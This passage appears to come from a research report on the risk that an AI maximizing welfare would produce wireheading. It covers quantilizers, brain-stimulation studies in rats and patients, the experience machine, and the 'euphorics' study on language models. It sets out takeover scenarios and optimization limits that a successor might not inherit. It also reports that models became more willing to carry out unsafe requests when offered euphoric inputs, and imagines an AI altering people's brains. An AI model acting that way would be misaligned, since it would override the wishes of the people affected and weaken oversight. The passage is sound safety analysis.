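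Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would do far better with such power than an AI that cared only about paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values do not lead to disaster even under extreme optimization, and an AI's differences might be of that kind. He also asks whether an AI's values could be made to saturate, so that beyond some point more of a good thing adds almost nothing. This is roughly how the AIs with logarithmic values in the table above differ from the AI that trades at a fixed rate.

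*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* comes closer to a claim about likelihood, because its theorem covers virtually every goal that contains too little information about what people want. But the model assumes that skilful pursuit of an arbitrary goal nearly always ends much worse than doing nothing useful. In the paper's example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent one with a random goal might rearrange the world beyond recognition. The assumption is plausible for a random goal but less obvious for one that already contains a good deal of human morality. In the same model, an AI whose abilities are limited to the right level produces valuable outcomes even with a flawed goal.

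### Quantilizers

Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit how hard an AI optimizes instead of relying on checks before release. They point to the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few per cent of a trusted set of actions. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the trusted set, or base distribution, might be the actions a human could take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them.

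Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a human helper is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans. The AI scores 999 of them accurately, and their true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The AI gives its highest score to the remaining plan, which is a disaster with a true value of −1,000.

| How the AI chooses | Chance of disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all the plans | 0.1% | 49 |
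| At random from the best 10% | 1% | 84 |
| At random from the best 1% | 10% | −10 |
| The highest-scoring plan | 100% | −1,000 |

A moderate amount of optimization is much better than none, but a little more wipes out the gain. The chance of disaster rises tenfold and then a hundredfold, the most a quantilizer's guarantee allows. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which plan is bad, but it depends on the percentage chosen. Demski and Garrabrant warn that tightening this percentage will seem to improve performance until it suddenly fails.

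Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a pinball game, an AI can earn points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers don't want. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing. By the true measure, they did better than ordinary maximizers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation of the recordings on only one and did somewhat worse on the other two. Carey also shows that quantilization's guarantee is useful when the score is too high for bad actions, but that if the score is mostly too low for good ones, either imitation or maximizing has a better guarantee.

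Small risks also accumulate. An AI that ran a 1 per cent chance of disaster with each decision would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster in 100 decisions. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and a reply under a Forethought essay on risk-averse AIs describes how to train one as an open problem. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes the more radical project of building agents with no function to maximize.

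### Would an AI limit its own welfare term?

People want an AI to quantilize because they don't trust its score, but an AI that judges welfare by its own standard has no such reason to do so. By that standard, the disastrous plan in the table is the best one, and choosing at random from the top 10 per cent would usually mean choosing a worse plan. The AI might still avoid the top-scoring plan if it regarded its standard as unfinished, because it would then have a reason to distrust very high scores.

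Developers could try to build the limit in before the AI became powerful, but the AI might not pass it on to its successors. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely hand decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. This helps prevent a single drastic step, but helps less against a long series of ordinary-looking upgrades.

A limit of this kind would probably help mainly by preventing a takeover. Hardly any human action comes close to seizing control of a star's output, so an AI that chose from human-like actions would be unlikely to take over. If an AI has taken over, most likely nobody gave it such a limit or the limit has already failed.

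An AI could also pursue its other goals without restraint and apply a limit only to what it does with people. It might choose their circumstances from the range of lives that humans have actually led, and a life from the best 1 per cent of those would be very good. But it would do this only if training had given it a preference for human lives to stay recognizably human, along with its concern for their welfare.

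## Brain stimulation in rats and patients

Since the 1950s, neuroscientists have known a crude way to put a brain into some of the states that ordinary life never produces. If an electrode is in the right place, an animal will work harder for a brief electric current than for food. Later research on the same brain systems has made it doubtful that the animals enjoyed the current as much as they seemed to.

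### Rats with a lever

James Olds and Peter Milner were studying sleep at McGill University in Montreal when one of their rats kept returning to the spot where it had received a current. To find out why, they implanted electrodes in 15 rats, with the tips in different regions, and put each rat in a box with a large lever. Pressing the lever sent between 0.5 and 5 volts to the electrode. As NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains, the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour. Olds and Milner recorded the share of 30-second intervals in which a rat pressed at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* gives the results by region, including these:

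| Position of the electrode | Rats | Intervals with a press, current on | Intervals with a press, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

Stimulating the septal area, near the middle of the forebrain, had the strongest effect. The rats in the last row pressed the lever only when it delivered no current, so they were probably avoiding the stimulation.

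The percentages do not measure how fast the rats pressed, because an interval with one press counts the same as an interval with thirty. In his account of the work, reposted on HedWeb as *James Olds*, Olds described a rat that pressed about once every five seconds. When the experimenter turned off the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

Other electrode positions produced much faster pressing. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that rats used to the box normally stepped on an unrewarded pedal about five times an hour. With an electrode in the posterior hypothalamus, they often pressed about 5,000 times an hour, and at one site in the midbrain they reached 7,000, or nearly twice a second. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Rats with forebrain electrodes stopped after a limited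 number of presses. One with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times when it had an hour a day, and still only about 1,000 times in total when it had a full 24 hours.

To test whether the rats were pressing out of some compulsion caused by being shut in a small box, Olds had hungry rats run a maze for the current. By the end of the test they ran as fast as hungry rats running for food. Their average time on the first run of the day, before they had felt any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 seconds on the fourth. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats endured far more pain to reach the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did to reach a meal.

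Later experimenters made rats choose between the current and things they needed. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, gave 16 thirsty rats half an hour a day with two levers, one for water and one for brain stimulation. The rats had no other chance to drink. After four days and a recovery period, Rossi and Stutz repeated the test with food instead of water. The same eight rats almost completely neglected the water in the first test and the food in the second. Seven of those eight, and none of the other rats, had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus.

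Rossi and Stutz tested whether the current had suppressed the rats' hunger and thirst. They recorded when each rat stimulated itself and later played the same pattern back into its brain while only the food or water lever worked. The rats pressed for food and water about as often as usual, so apparently they had still been hungry and thirsty but had preferred the current.

This result also removes what seems most horrible about the experiment, which is that the rats went without food. They did so because pressing for the current used up the time they had for eating. An AI that wanted to keep people in such a state could supply both the current and the food, so nobody would starve. The remaining question would be how good the state was for the person in it.

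### Patients with a button

Patients, unlike rats, can describe what the current feels like. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in psychiatric patients in 1950. His best-known subject is a 24-year-old man whom he called B-19. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's 1972 account of what happened when he gave B-19 a push-button device. B-19 stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in one three-hour period, and 1,500 and 900 times on other occasions. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and protested each time Heath took the device away. At 1,500 presses in three hours, he was pressing about once every seven seconds, close to the pace of Olds's early rat.

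In this experiment, Heath tried to make B-19, a gay man, heterosexual. B-19 had a history of epilepsy, depression and drug abuse, and was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so it is doubtful how freely he consented. Heath showed him a pornographic film and later paid a prostitute $50 to have sex with him while Heath stimulated his brain. Heath said that B-19 later had a ten-month affair with a married woman, but a later review of Heath's work casts doubt on whether the treatment changed him. According to The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains*, Heath did similar work on women he considered frigid.

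The evidence is also weaker because B-19 was describing his feelings to Heath, who controlled his treatment and wanted it to work. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of using inadequate controls and reading what he wanted into the data. The number of presses is probably more reliable than B-19's account of how the presses felt.

Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two patients with several electrodes each, and concludes that patients will stimulate some regions very often for reasons other than pleasure. The button one patient pressed most often made him feel he was about to recover a memory. He never recovered it and found the feeling frustrating, but he kept pressing.

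Doctors implanted an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's right thalamus to treat chronic pain, and the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. Portenoy and colleagues (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, concluded that the case establishes a potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes their description. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to increase the current. Over the last two years she had attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself and did almost nothing else. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

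Most of the time, this woman chose the current over everything else in her life. She would count as doing extremely well if her welfare were measured by those choices.

### How wanting and liking separate

Olds at first took the pressing as a sign of pleasure. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has argued since the late 1980s that it is better evidence of *wanting* (being driven to pursue something) than of *liking* (finding it pleasant). The two usually go together, but he thinks they depend on different brain processes.

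To show this he needed a sign of pleasure that did not depend on how hard an animal would work, so he used its facial and body reactions. Rats, monkeys and human babies all stick out their tongues rhythmically when they taste something sweet, and gape when they taste something bitter. In the taste reactivity test, researchers run a solution straight into a rat's mouth through a tube, so the rat doesn't have to seek it. They then count the reactions frame by frame on video.

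Berridge and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. Many people still think of dopamine, a chemical messenger, as the brain's pleasure signal. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if nobody had fed them, yet they reacted to sugar in their mouths as other rats do. *On the physiology of jouissance*, a review by psychoanalytically minded researchers, also cites evidence that interfering with dopamine does not alter these reactions.

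In 1991, Berridge and Heath's critic Valenstein reported the opposite separation, wanting without liking. They studied rats that began eating whenever a current stimulated the lateral hypothalamus. If the current made food taste better, the rats should have shown more signs of liking it. They showed no more than usual, and sometimes showed more disgust. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* (2024) also treats hypothalamic stimulation as producing motivated wanting, which need not be pleasant.

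There is some human evidence too. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge reviews studies in which L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine in the brain, did not make ordinary people rate their feelings as more pleasant. The size of the dopamine surge caused by L-DOPA or amphetamine was a much better predictor of how much people wanted more of the drug than of how much they liked it. A 2026 review, *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, applies the same distinction between wanting and liking to tempting foods, which people can become more driven to eat without enjoying them more.

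Liking does increase when researchers stimulate certain small areas of the brain with certain drugs. Neuroscientists call these areas hedonic hotspots, and have found them in the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum, the brainstem and parts of the cortex. Murata and Berridge (2026) reported another in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*. They injected each of three drugs into the front inner part of the olfactory tubercle, a region on the underside of the forebrain, in 13 rats. All three drugs increased the rats' liking reactions to a weak sugar solution. In 12 other rats, injections slightly further to the side did not increase liking, and one of the drugs reduced it. In a separate group, injecting that drug into the new hotspot also increased activity in two of the known ones, which suggests that the hotspots work as a network.

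The injections made sugar more pleasant, but the rats showed no signs of liking before the sugar arrived. If human hotspots work similarly, an AI could not produce the greatest pleasure just by switching them on. It would also have to give people something to enjoy, or imitate the signals that a pleasant taste or touch sends to the brain. That is a small obstacle for an AI able to redesign nervous systems, but the simplest picture of a wirehead, a brain with a current running into its pleasure centre, is probably wrong.

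### Disputes over the distinction

By contrast, Rolls (2025) argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that the same reward system serves both motivation and emotion. In his theory, motivation is the state in which an animal works for a reward it expects, and emotion is the state it enters when the reward arrives or fails to arrive. Wanting and liking would then normally share a single value, but they would seem to separate when an action had become a habit, because a habit can continue after its reward has lost all value.

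Habit might explain part of what happened to Portenoy's patient, who had used her stimulator for years. It is a weaker explanation for Olds's rats, which learned to press within a minute or two, and for people's desire for a drug they have just taken.

Berridge's use of facial reactions to measure pleasure is also open to question. Babies born without most of their brains still make the usual faces in response to sweet and bitter tastes, so the faces might be reflexes that involve no feeling. Berridge can reply that in an intact animal the reactions depend on much more than the brainstem. Hunger increases them, and sugar loses its appeal for a rat that has learned to associate it with sickness. The faces are therefore good evidence that the brain is evaluating the taste, though they don't settle whether the rat feels anything.

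Dopamine may also contribute to some human pleasures. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues found that people enjoyed music more after taking L-DOPA than after a placebo, and less after taking a drug that blocks dopamine. Expectation is a large part of the pleasure of music, so music may differ from sugar in this respect. The result is a reason not to treat wanting and liking as wholly separate in people. But the argument about welfare depends only on the weaker claim that an intervention can greatly increase one without increasing the other, and the evidence for that claim is strong.

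### Choices, pleasure and reports

An AI could judge people's welfare by what they choose, how much pleasure they feel or what they say about their lives. In ordinary life these measures mostly give the same result, because people usually choose things they enjoy and speak well of them. The results can differ greatly when something acts directly on the brain.

Suppose three people have each spent a month in a different condition, and an AI wants to give everyone the best of the three. Ana has an electrode like the one in Portenoy's patient. Ben has had a treatment that makes every taste and touch intensely pleasant, but he has little drive to seek these pleasures and thinks his life has become rather empty. Cora has an ordinary life and work she is proud of. The numbers are invented.

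| Person | Hours of dull work they would do for another day in this condition | Pleasure, judged from brain activity (0–10) | Satisfaction they report (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Cora | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The order is Ana, Cora, Ben by choices; Ben, Cora, Ana by pleasure; and Cora, Ben, Ana by reports. An AI that maximized what people would work for might therefore give everyone Ana's electrode, even though she is the least happy of the three, both by pleasure and by her own report.

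Cora never comes last, so an AI that combined all three measures might leave people with lives like hers. That protection depends on there being only three options. An AI that could combine Ben's pleasure with Ana's drive, and also make the person give high ratings, could create a fourth condition that beats Cora's on every measure. Using several measures makes cheating harder for an optimizer that can affect only one of them, but it protects people much less from an AI that can affect them all.

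Another problem with the choice standard is that people make conflicting choices. Portenoy's patient chose to turn up the dial, but she also chose to ask her family to take the stimulator away. Most people would say that she really wanted it taken away. But she turned the dial far more often than she asked for this, so an AI that counted choices, or measured how much effort went into them, would conclude that she wanted the stimulation. To reach the opposite conclusion, the AI would need to give extra weight to what people choose when their craving is weaker, or to their wishes about their lives as a whole.

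### Would people refuse the greatest pleasure?

The electrode cases are good evidence against judging welfare by effort or choice alone. They are much weaker evidence against judging it by pleasure, because Portenoy's patient was anxious and detached, and Heath's earlier patient was frustrated. An AI that maximized pleasure would have no reason to put anyone in either patient's condition. Whether the condition it would choose instead would be bad for people is a philosophical question, and discussions of it usually start with Nozick's experience machine.

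Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug in. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is hardly any kind of person. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans have made. Nozick let everyone else plug in too, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after others.

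Many philosophers took it for granted that nearly everyone would refuse, and that this refuted hedonism. But people may refuse because they are attached to the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life in such a machine and could now leave it. Among students told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. Among those told nothing about their real life, 46 per cent chose to stay, and among those told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half did.

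In the last case, a student who cared mainly about reality should have left, and so should one who cared mainly about pleasure, if being a rich artist in Monaco sounded more enjoyable than being a student. Attachment to a familiar life explains the choice to stay better than either motive does. But about half the students left when they knew nothing about the life they were going to, which suggests that reality mattered to many of them.

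Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), found that 84 per cent of the people he asked Nozick's question would refuse to plug in. Some gave reasons that the story rules out, such as the risk of the machine breaking down. Weijers then asked others to choose on behalf of a stranger who had already spent about half his life in a machine without knowing it. These respondents were not choosing for themselves, and the stranger was already familiar with both lives. About 55 per cent chose the machine for him.

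The method of delivery also matters. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that roughly three in ten people would plug into Nozick's machine, while about half would take a pill that gave them similar experiences. Nearly nine in ten would take a pill that improved how well they functioned in real life. So part of the resistance is to being plugged into a machine, but people are much more willing to accept help with their real lives than pleasant illusions.

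These surveys make the refusal to plug in a weaker argument against hedonism than it once seemed, but they don't support hedonism, since large numbers of people reject the machine in almost every version. They do support asking people individually. An AI that did so would find many who wanted the machine and many who didn't, and could let both groups have their way, whereas an AI that maximized pleasure would plug in everybody.

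It would also offer something stranger than Nozick's experience machine, which lets a person seem to write novels and make friends. A brain held at the greatest possible pleasure might be unable to have such experiences, so someone could happily accept the machine and still be appalled by this.

### The hedonist's defence

Hedonists reply that we feel horror because we imagine the blissful person from outside, see somebody lying still and doing nothing, and think how bored we would be. But the person isn't bored, and by assumption feels better than anyone has ever felt. Nobody alive has experienced such a state, so our dislike of it may be weak evidence that it is bad.

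They can also explain why people care about reality without accepting that it is good in itself. Matthew Silverstein argued in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) that we come to desire things other than happiness because pursuing them generally makes us happy. People who care about real friends and real achievements usually end up happier than people who chase pleasure directly, so it isn't surprising that they keep caring when a philosopher describes a case in which this no longer makes them happier. If Silverstein is right, an intuition that developed this way can't show that friendship has value apart from the happiness it brings.

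This is a respectable argument, but it isn't enough to establish hedonism. Explaining how someone came to value friendship doesn't show that they are mistaken to value it, and one could explain pleasure in a similar way, since it evolved because it helped animals reproduce. The hedonist also has to claim that pleasure is obviously good to anyone who feels it, in a way that contact with reality is not. Many people find that convincing, and others don't.

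Roger Crisp, who defends hedonism, devised one of the most awkward thought experiments for the view. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster, which feels only a very mild pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If pleasure simply adds up, a long enough oyster life must be better than Haydn's, although hardly anyone would choose it. A hedonist can accept this conclusion or say that no amount of faint pleasure equals certain better pleasures. Either answer would still allow an AI to fill the future with a single experience of the right kind.

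Even a hedonist should be nervous about leaving the matter to the AI, because hedonists value pleasure that somebody feels. Berridge often puts "liking" in quotation marks because he means a reaction in the brain that can occur without any conscious feeling. In an experiment he published with Piotr Winkielman and Julia Wilbarger in 2005, thirsty people saw smiling or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those who saw smiling faces then poured and drank more of a fruit drink, but reported no difference in mood. In ordinary life, the brain's reaction and the conscious feeling probably go together closely enough that an AI could use the reaction to measure the feeling. If it then looked for the arrangement of neurons with the strongest possible reaction, it might find one in which nobody felt anything.

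## Inputs optimized to make language models happy

Searching for the strongest reaction a human brain can produce would be unethical, but researchers have run a similar search on language models. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues measured which experiences 56 AI models preferred, then looked for inputs that would raise some of those models' scores as high as possible. Here people optimized the AI's welfare, the reverse of the scenario in this report, but the experiment is still a direct, small-scale test of what happens when one agent maximizes another's measured welfare.

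The Center, a nonprofit research group, uses "functional wellbeing" to mean behavior that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being that clearly had moral status. A model has functional wellbeing if it consistently behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it feels anything.

### From choices to scores

The researchers used transcripts of conversations between users and AI assistants, covering more than 300 categories, including clerical chores, creative work and abuse. They showed a model two transcripts, labelled as if the model had been the assistant in both, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". The model could answer only A or B.

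From many such choices, they estimated an average value μ for each experience and a spread σ, which allows for the model's choices being less consistent about some experiences than others. The predicted probability that the model prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. If two experiences score 0.70 and −0.33, and each has a spread of 0.7 (a made-up value), the model should choose the first about 85 per cent of the time.

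The Center for AI Safety published these average scores, among others, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Type of conversation | Score |
|---|---|
| User shares good personal news | +2.30 |
| Creative or intellectual work | +1.32 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| Helping with deception or fraud | −1.13 |
| Writing junk text to attract search engines | −1.17 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
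| User tries to trick the model into breaking its rules | −1.63 |

Choices between single experiences can show that one is better than another, but not whether either is good, because adding 10 to every score would predict the same choices. Comparing bundles of experiences can in principle show this, since an experience is bad if adding it makes a bundle less attractive. Ren and colleagues report a zero point between good and bad experiences, so positive scores in the table are supposed to indicate good experiences and negative scores bad ones.

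Models also rated, from 1 to 7, how happy each experience had made them. Across 42 models, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was higher in larger models. When models had a tool for ending a conversation, they tended to use it more in conversations with low scores.

### Making the inputs

Ren and colleagues called the inputs they optimized for high scores "euphorics". They made euphoric texts by using reinforcement learning to find text that a model would prefer in hypothetical comparisons. In some runs, the text also had to describe something that could plausibly happen.

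The restricted texts describe idyllic scenes. One text for Qwen 2.5 72B lists sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread, soft grass under bare feet, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea. Qwen has no body, so the list presumably comes from what people write about being happy. According to the Center for AI Safety, models preferred descriptions of mundane scenes, such as a cozy afternoon, to curing cancer. In settings that the researchers call contrived, models also chose the euphoric text over saving a human life.

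Images are easier to optimize because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. The researchers started with a 256-by-256-pixel image of random noise. At each step, they calculated how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's preference for the image, then adjusted all the pixels to raise it. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walkthrough of the paper, describes a 500-step run on Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, a version of the model that accepts images. The image's score began at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps, and levelled off near 4.5.

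The finished images look like coloured static to people. The models described them as kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, or a blue-skinned Buddha in a garden with deer and butterflies. When researchers had models rank images together with 644 written descriptions, the models ranked the euphoric images above 97 to 100 per cent of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends".

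The researchers also made inputs that lower the score, and they advise against further work of this kind without strong support from the research community.

### What changed besides the score

The optimization used only choices between A and B, but other measures also changed. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that models that saw euphoric images rated their mood at 6.5 out of 7 on average, up from 5.3, and wrote more positive text. The share of test conversations that did not register as clearly negative rose from 79.3 to 96.3 per cent.

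In another experiment, a model chose among four unlabelled options in each of 100 rounds. One option led to euphoric images. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. The three models tested picked the euphoric option 61, 78 and 82 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. The prospect of a euphoric image also made models more likely to carry out unsafe requests, though mostly by less than five percentage points.

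The images caused no meaningful drop in the models' performance on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, conversation, instruction following and programming. So the models were not simply confused, and someone who tested only their abilities would have found nothing wrong.

### A maximum nobody would have named

Most of the scores for ordinary conversations look sensible. Good news and interesting work come near the top, while fraud and junk text come near the bottom. But the input optimized to make a model happy was a square of static, which nobody would have guessed from these scores. Someone who had seen only them might have expected an absorbing project with a grateful user.

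Edge instantiation predicts this result. The run on Qwen also shows how the result depends on the strength of the search. An optimizer limited to existing photographs would have found a pleasant picture, but the optimizer in this run could set every pixel and surpassed the best of those photographs within the first sixth of the run.

This experiment is weaker evidence for Goodhart's law than the experiments on reward models, in which a separate gold score fell while the proxy rose. Ren and colleagues had no gold score for a model's welfare, and their other measures rose along with the one they optimized. Someone who thinks welfare consists of whatever these measures detect could say that the static is wonderful for the model and that only human prejudice makes it look like a failure.

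A developer's similar attempt looks more like a failure of the measure. *The Week Outcry Woke Up* describes trying to improve the wellbeing of Outcry, a chatbot trained on activist literature, with a soft prompt, a set of optimized numbers given to a model in place of words. The soft prompt eventually won every comparison in the held-out test. But when the developer applied the study's wellbeing measure to twenty of Outcry's conversations, he or she found no improvement. This is one person's report on a small sample, but it shows that success in the comparisons doesn't always mean improvement on other measures.

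### How much the restriction helped

Without the restriction, even the texts stopped looking human. *Deconstruct* (2026), a machine-written critique of the study, quotes the researchers as saying that unconstrained inputs can seem "alien and meaningless to humans" while producing extreme responses. *When Will Enough Be Enough?*, an essay arguing that AIs already deserve moral consideration, objects that people shouldn't expect a nonhuman mind to enjoy only what humans enjoy.

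Requiring the scene to be feasible led the search to something most people would recognize as pleasant, even though it was still looking for the highest score. This counts against the idea that every constraint just moves the search to another horrible extreme.

The restriction did not fix how the models weighed one good against another. A cozy afternoon is a reasonable thing to like, but an agent that would give up a cure for cancer to get one has strange priorities. However, the models' choices had no real consequences, and people also respond more strongly to a vivid scene than to a short phrase about a distant benefit. Many people would feel happier during an afternoon with their family than on reading that a disease had been cured, yet they would choose the cure if the choice were real.

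Requiring that the texts describe things that "could plausibly happen" kept them from becoming strange, but the same rule would also protect people less from a powerful AI. Today's readers take the phrase to cover things like sunlight and fresh bread. If an AI could rebuild nervous systems, the phrase would also cover keeping a brain permanently at its greatest pleasure.

### Did the images fool the measure?

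Since 2013, researchers have known that changes to an image too small for people to notice can make a neural network misclassify it completely. Ren and colleagues used essentially the same technique to raise a preference score. A sceptic could say that they found a flaw in the network's vision and called it happiness. The descriptions support this, because they mention kittens and Buddhas that weren't in the images. If a network processes static as if it were a picture of a laughing baby, it isn't surprising that it ranks the static highly and then writes cheerful text.

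Gioino (2026), in the Fortune article *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, quotes Ren's reply that the way several measures move together "points to the construct of wellbeing as a robust one". This is a fair answer to the claim that the images affected only the A-or-B choice, but it doesn't show that the common cause is welfare. A network could have one internal signal for "this is a positive scene" that influences its choices, ratings and tone, and an optimizer that raised this signal would move all three.

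The euphoric images also had little or no effect on models other than the one they were made for. Ordinary adversarial images often fool several classifiers, whereas the euphoric images seem to depend on details of one network. That makes it less likely that the search found something good for language models in general. But people's tastes differ too, and the images could still be good for the model they were made for.

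The measures may disagree more than their joint movement suggests. *A J-space based metric for model valence* compared models' reports of their state with an internal signal that seemed to track how positive that state was. The reports of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, were more positive than the signal, and those of Mistral Small 24B were more negative. An optimizer that raised the reports might not change the internal state. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* warns that raising only the reports could be worse than doing nothing, because it would hide the outward signs of a problem.

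### Does the score track a feeling?

A good measure of preference might still show nothing about whether a model feels good or bad. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) examined this study and two others for evidence of functional valence, meaning states that play the same role in a system as pleasant and unpleasant feelings do in people, whether or not the system is conscious of them. The studies meet the easier conditions, since they found internal states that can be positive or negative, vary in strength, and respond to events fairly systematically. In Ren's study, a simple readout of the models' internal activity predicted choices with 82.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.6 per cent for the fitted scores.

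Williams argues that the results have other possible explanations. The scores might reflect goals that the model pursues without enjoyment. They might also reflect judgments about which events are good, just as a person can know that gold is valuable but feel nothing on seeing it. Or the model might be playing a character. Asking which experience made it "more happy" assumes that it can be happy, which could prompt it to answer as a happy or sad assistant would.

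Models' use of the tool for ending conversations doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. If training taught a model which requests are inappropriate, that knowledge could make it both end such conversations and report that they made it sad. The researchers also did not test whether directly altering the internal state would by itself make a model end a conversation.

Williams adds that nobody tested a matching action that would let a model prolong a good experience. The experiment with four options comes close, since the models kept going back to the euphoric images. But Olds's rats kept going back to their lever too, and a language model could also want something without liking it, if it has anything like liking at all.

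Pain and pleasure are also felt as one's own, and language models may lack this. Researchers at Anthropic found that one of the company's models used the same internal patterns to represent the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in a story. We would expect this if the model keeps track of what everyone in a conversation would feel, as a novelist does. The finding does not rule out that the model has feelings of its own, and Williams considers the question wide open.

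Ren and colleagues don't claim that the models are conscious. They also accept that developers reward models for emotionally appropriate answers, so a model that seems distressed or grateful may just be good at seeming so. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that the assistant may be a character, and that what seems good for the character may not be good for the system behind it.

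Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the whole approach in a position paper, *AI Welfare Is Bullshit*. They argue that developers can turn a model's expressions of distress up or down in training, so these expressions cannot serve as independent evidence of its welfare. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) replies that good experiments are possible and proposes three tests for when to attribute such a state to a model. In *AI Wellbeing*, a philosophical paper with the same title as Ren's study, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some AI agents could have wellbeing without being conscious. If they are right, the lack of evidence that the models feel anything would not settle whether the euphorics did them any good.

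### From models to people

A search like this would be much harder to run on a human. The researchers could calculate exactly how each pixel affected a network's preference, repeat the calculation hundreds of times, and restart from the same state, but nobody can do that with a brain. Brains also adapt to repeated stimulation, while the networks stayed fixed during the tests. No known pattern of static makes people feel ecstatic, and the weakness that the images exploited may be unique to artificial networks. An AI that could simulate a particular person's brain in detail would avoid most of the practical limits, but the brain might have no comparable weakness.

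The doubt about whether language models feel anything applies less to humans, who certainly have feelings. An AI that found the strongest stimulus for a human brain might produce real and enormous pleasure. Critics could not then object that the AI had merely raised a score without improving how people felt. They would have to argue, against hedonists, that welfare consists of more than pleasure.

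The warning about relying on several measures at once does carry over to humans. Ren's study optimized inputs using only the models' choices, yet the models' reports also improved and their abilities did not suffer. A human might likewise choose an equally strange condition, report being happy in it and continue to function well.

The study also shows a weakness in consulting people after changing their condition. The researchers asked the models thousands of times what they preferred, but the optimized image was already affecting the models when they chose, so the questions only resembled the respect for others' wishes that Christiano had in mind. An AI could likewise put people in a new condition and then ask whether they liked it better than the old one.

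## Blind hens and livestock bred not to suffer

Since the 1980s, some scientists and philosophers have suggested changing farm animals to remove abilities that make farm life hard to bear, partly for the animals' own benefit. A hen can't tell anyone whether she likes a new condition better than her old one, so the people who keep her have to judge from her eggs, feathers and behavior.

### Hens that cannot see

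Laying hens often pull out one another's feathers, and some kill and eat their flockmates. More room doesn't reliably solve this. Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Blind Hens' Challenge* that hens kept outside cages often die at a higher rate than hens in well-equipped cages.

Some chickens are blind from birth. *An Autosomal Recessive Blind Mutant in the Chicken* (Gum, Otis and colleagues, 1980) traced one form of blindness to a single recessive gene, rc, which leaves the retina without rods or cones. Ahmed Ali, at the University of British Columbia, later compared blind hens of this strain with sighted ones for two months. Each hen had either 1,000 square centimetres of space, a little over one and a half sheets of printer paper, or 2,000.

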